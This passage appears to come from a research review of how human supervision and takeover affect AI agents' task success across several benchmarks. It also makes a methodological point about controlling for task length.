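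Ou, Huq and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, *HAS-Bench* and *ProSoftArena* each compare the same tasks with and without help, so the objection does not explain their results. In *ProSoftArena*, the gains from human takeover were larger on harder tasks, the opposite of what the objection implies.

Most of these tasks are short. In CowPilot, they averaged 7.5 steps when people worked with GPT-4o. On a task of several hours, errors have more time to build up, but a supervisor also has more time to lose attention. Experiments on short tasks cannot show which effect is larger.

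Reports on longer tasks suggest that people still help agents a great deal. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants to recall the most serious difficulty in each of their tasks with AI agents. Among 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty and response, human help resolved the difficulty in 76% and the agents recovered on their own in 23%. People usually gave information or direction and rarely did the work themselves. The report also cites OpenAI's finding that people intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Some long tasks that agents appear to complete alone may therefore have succeeded because of supervision.

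Researchers can also overcorrect for task length. When people could take over from Qwen2.5-VL in *ProSoftArena*, the average run fell from 44.6 steps to 12.5. Comparing only runs with the same number of steps would hide part of the benefit of supervision, because the takeovers made the runs shorter. Researchers should group tasks by a measure fixed before the run starts, such as the time a skilled person would need.
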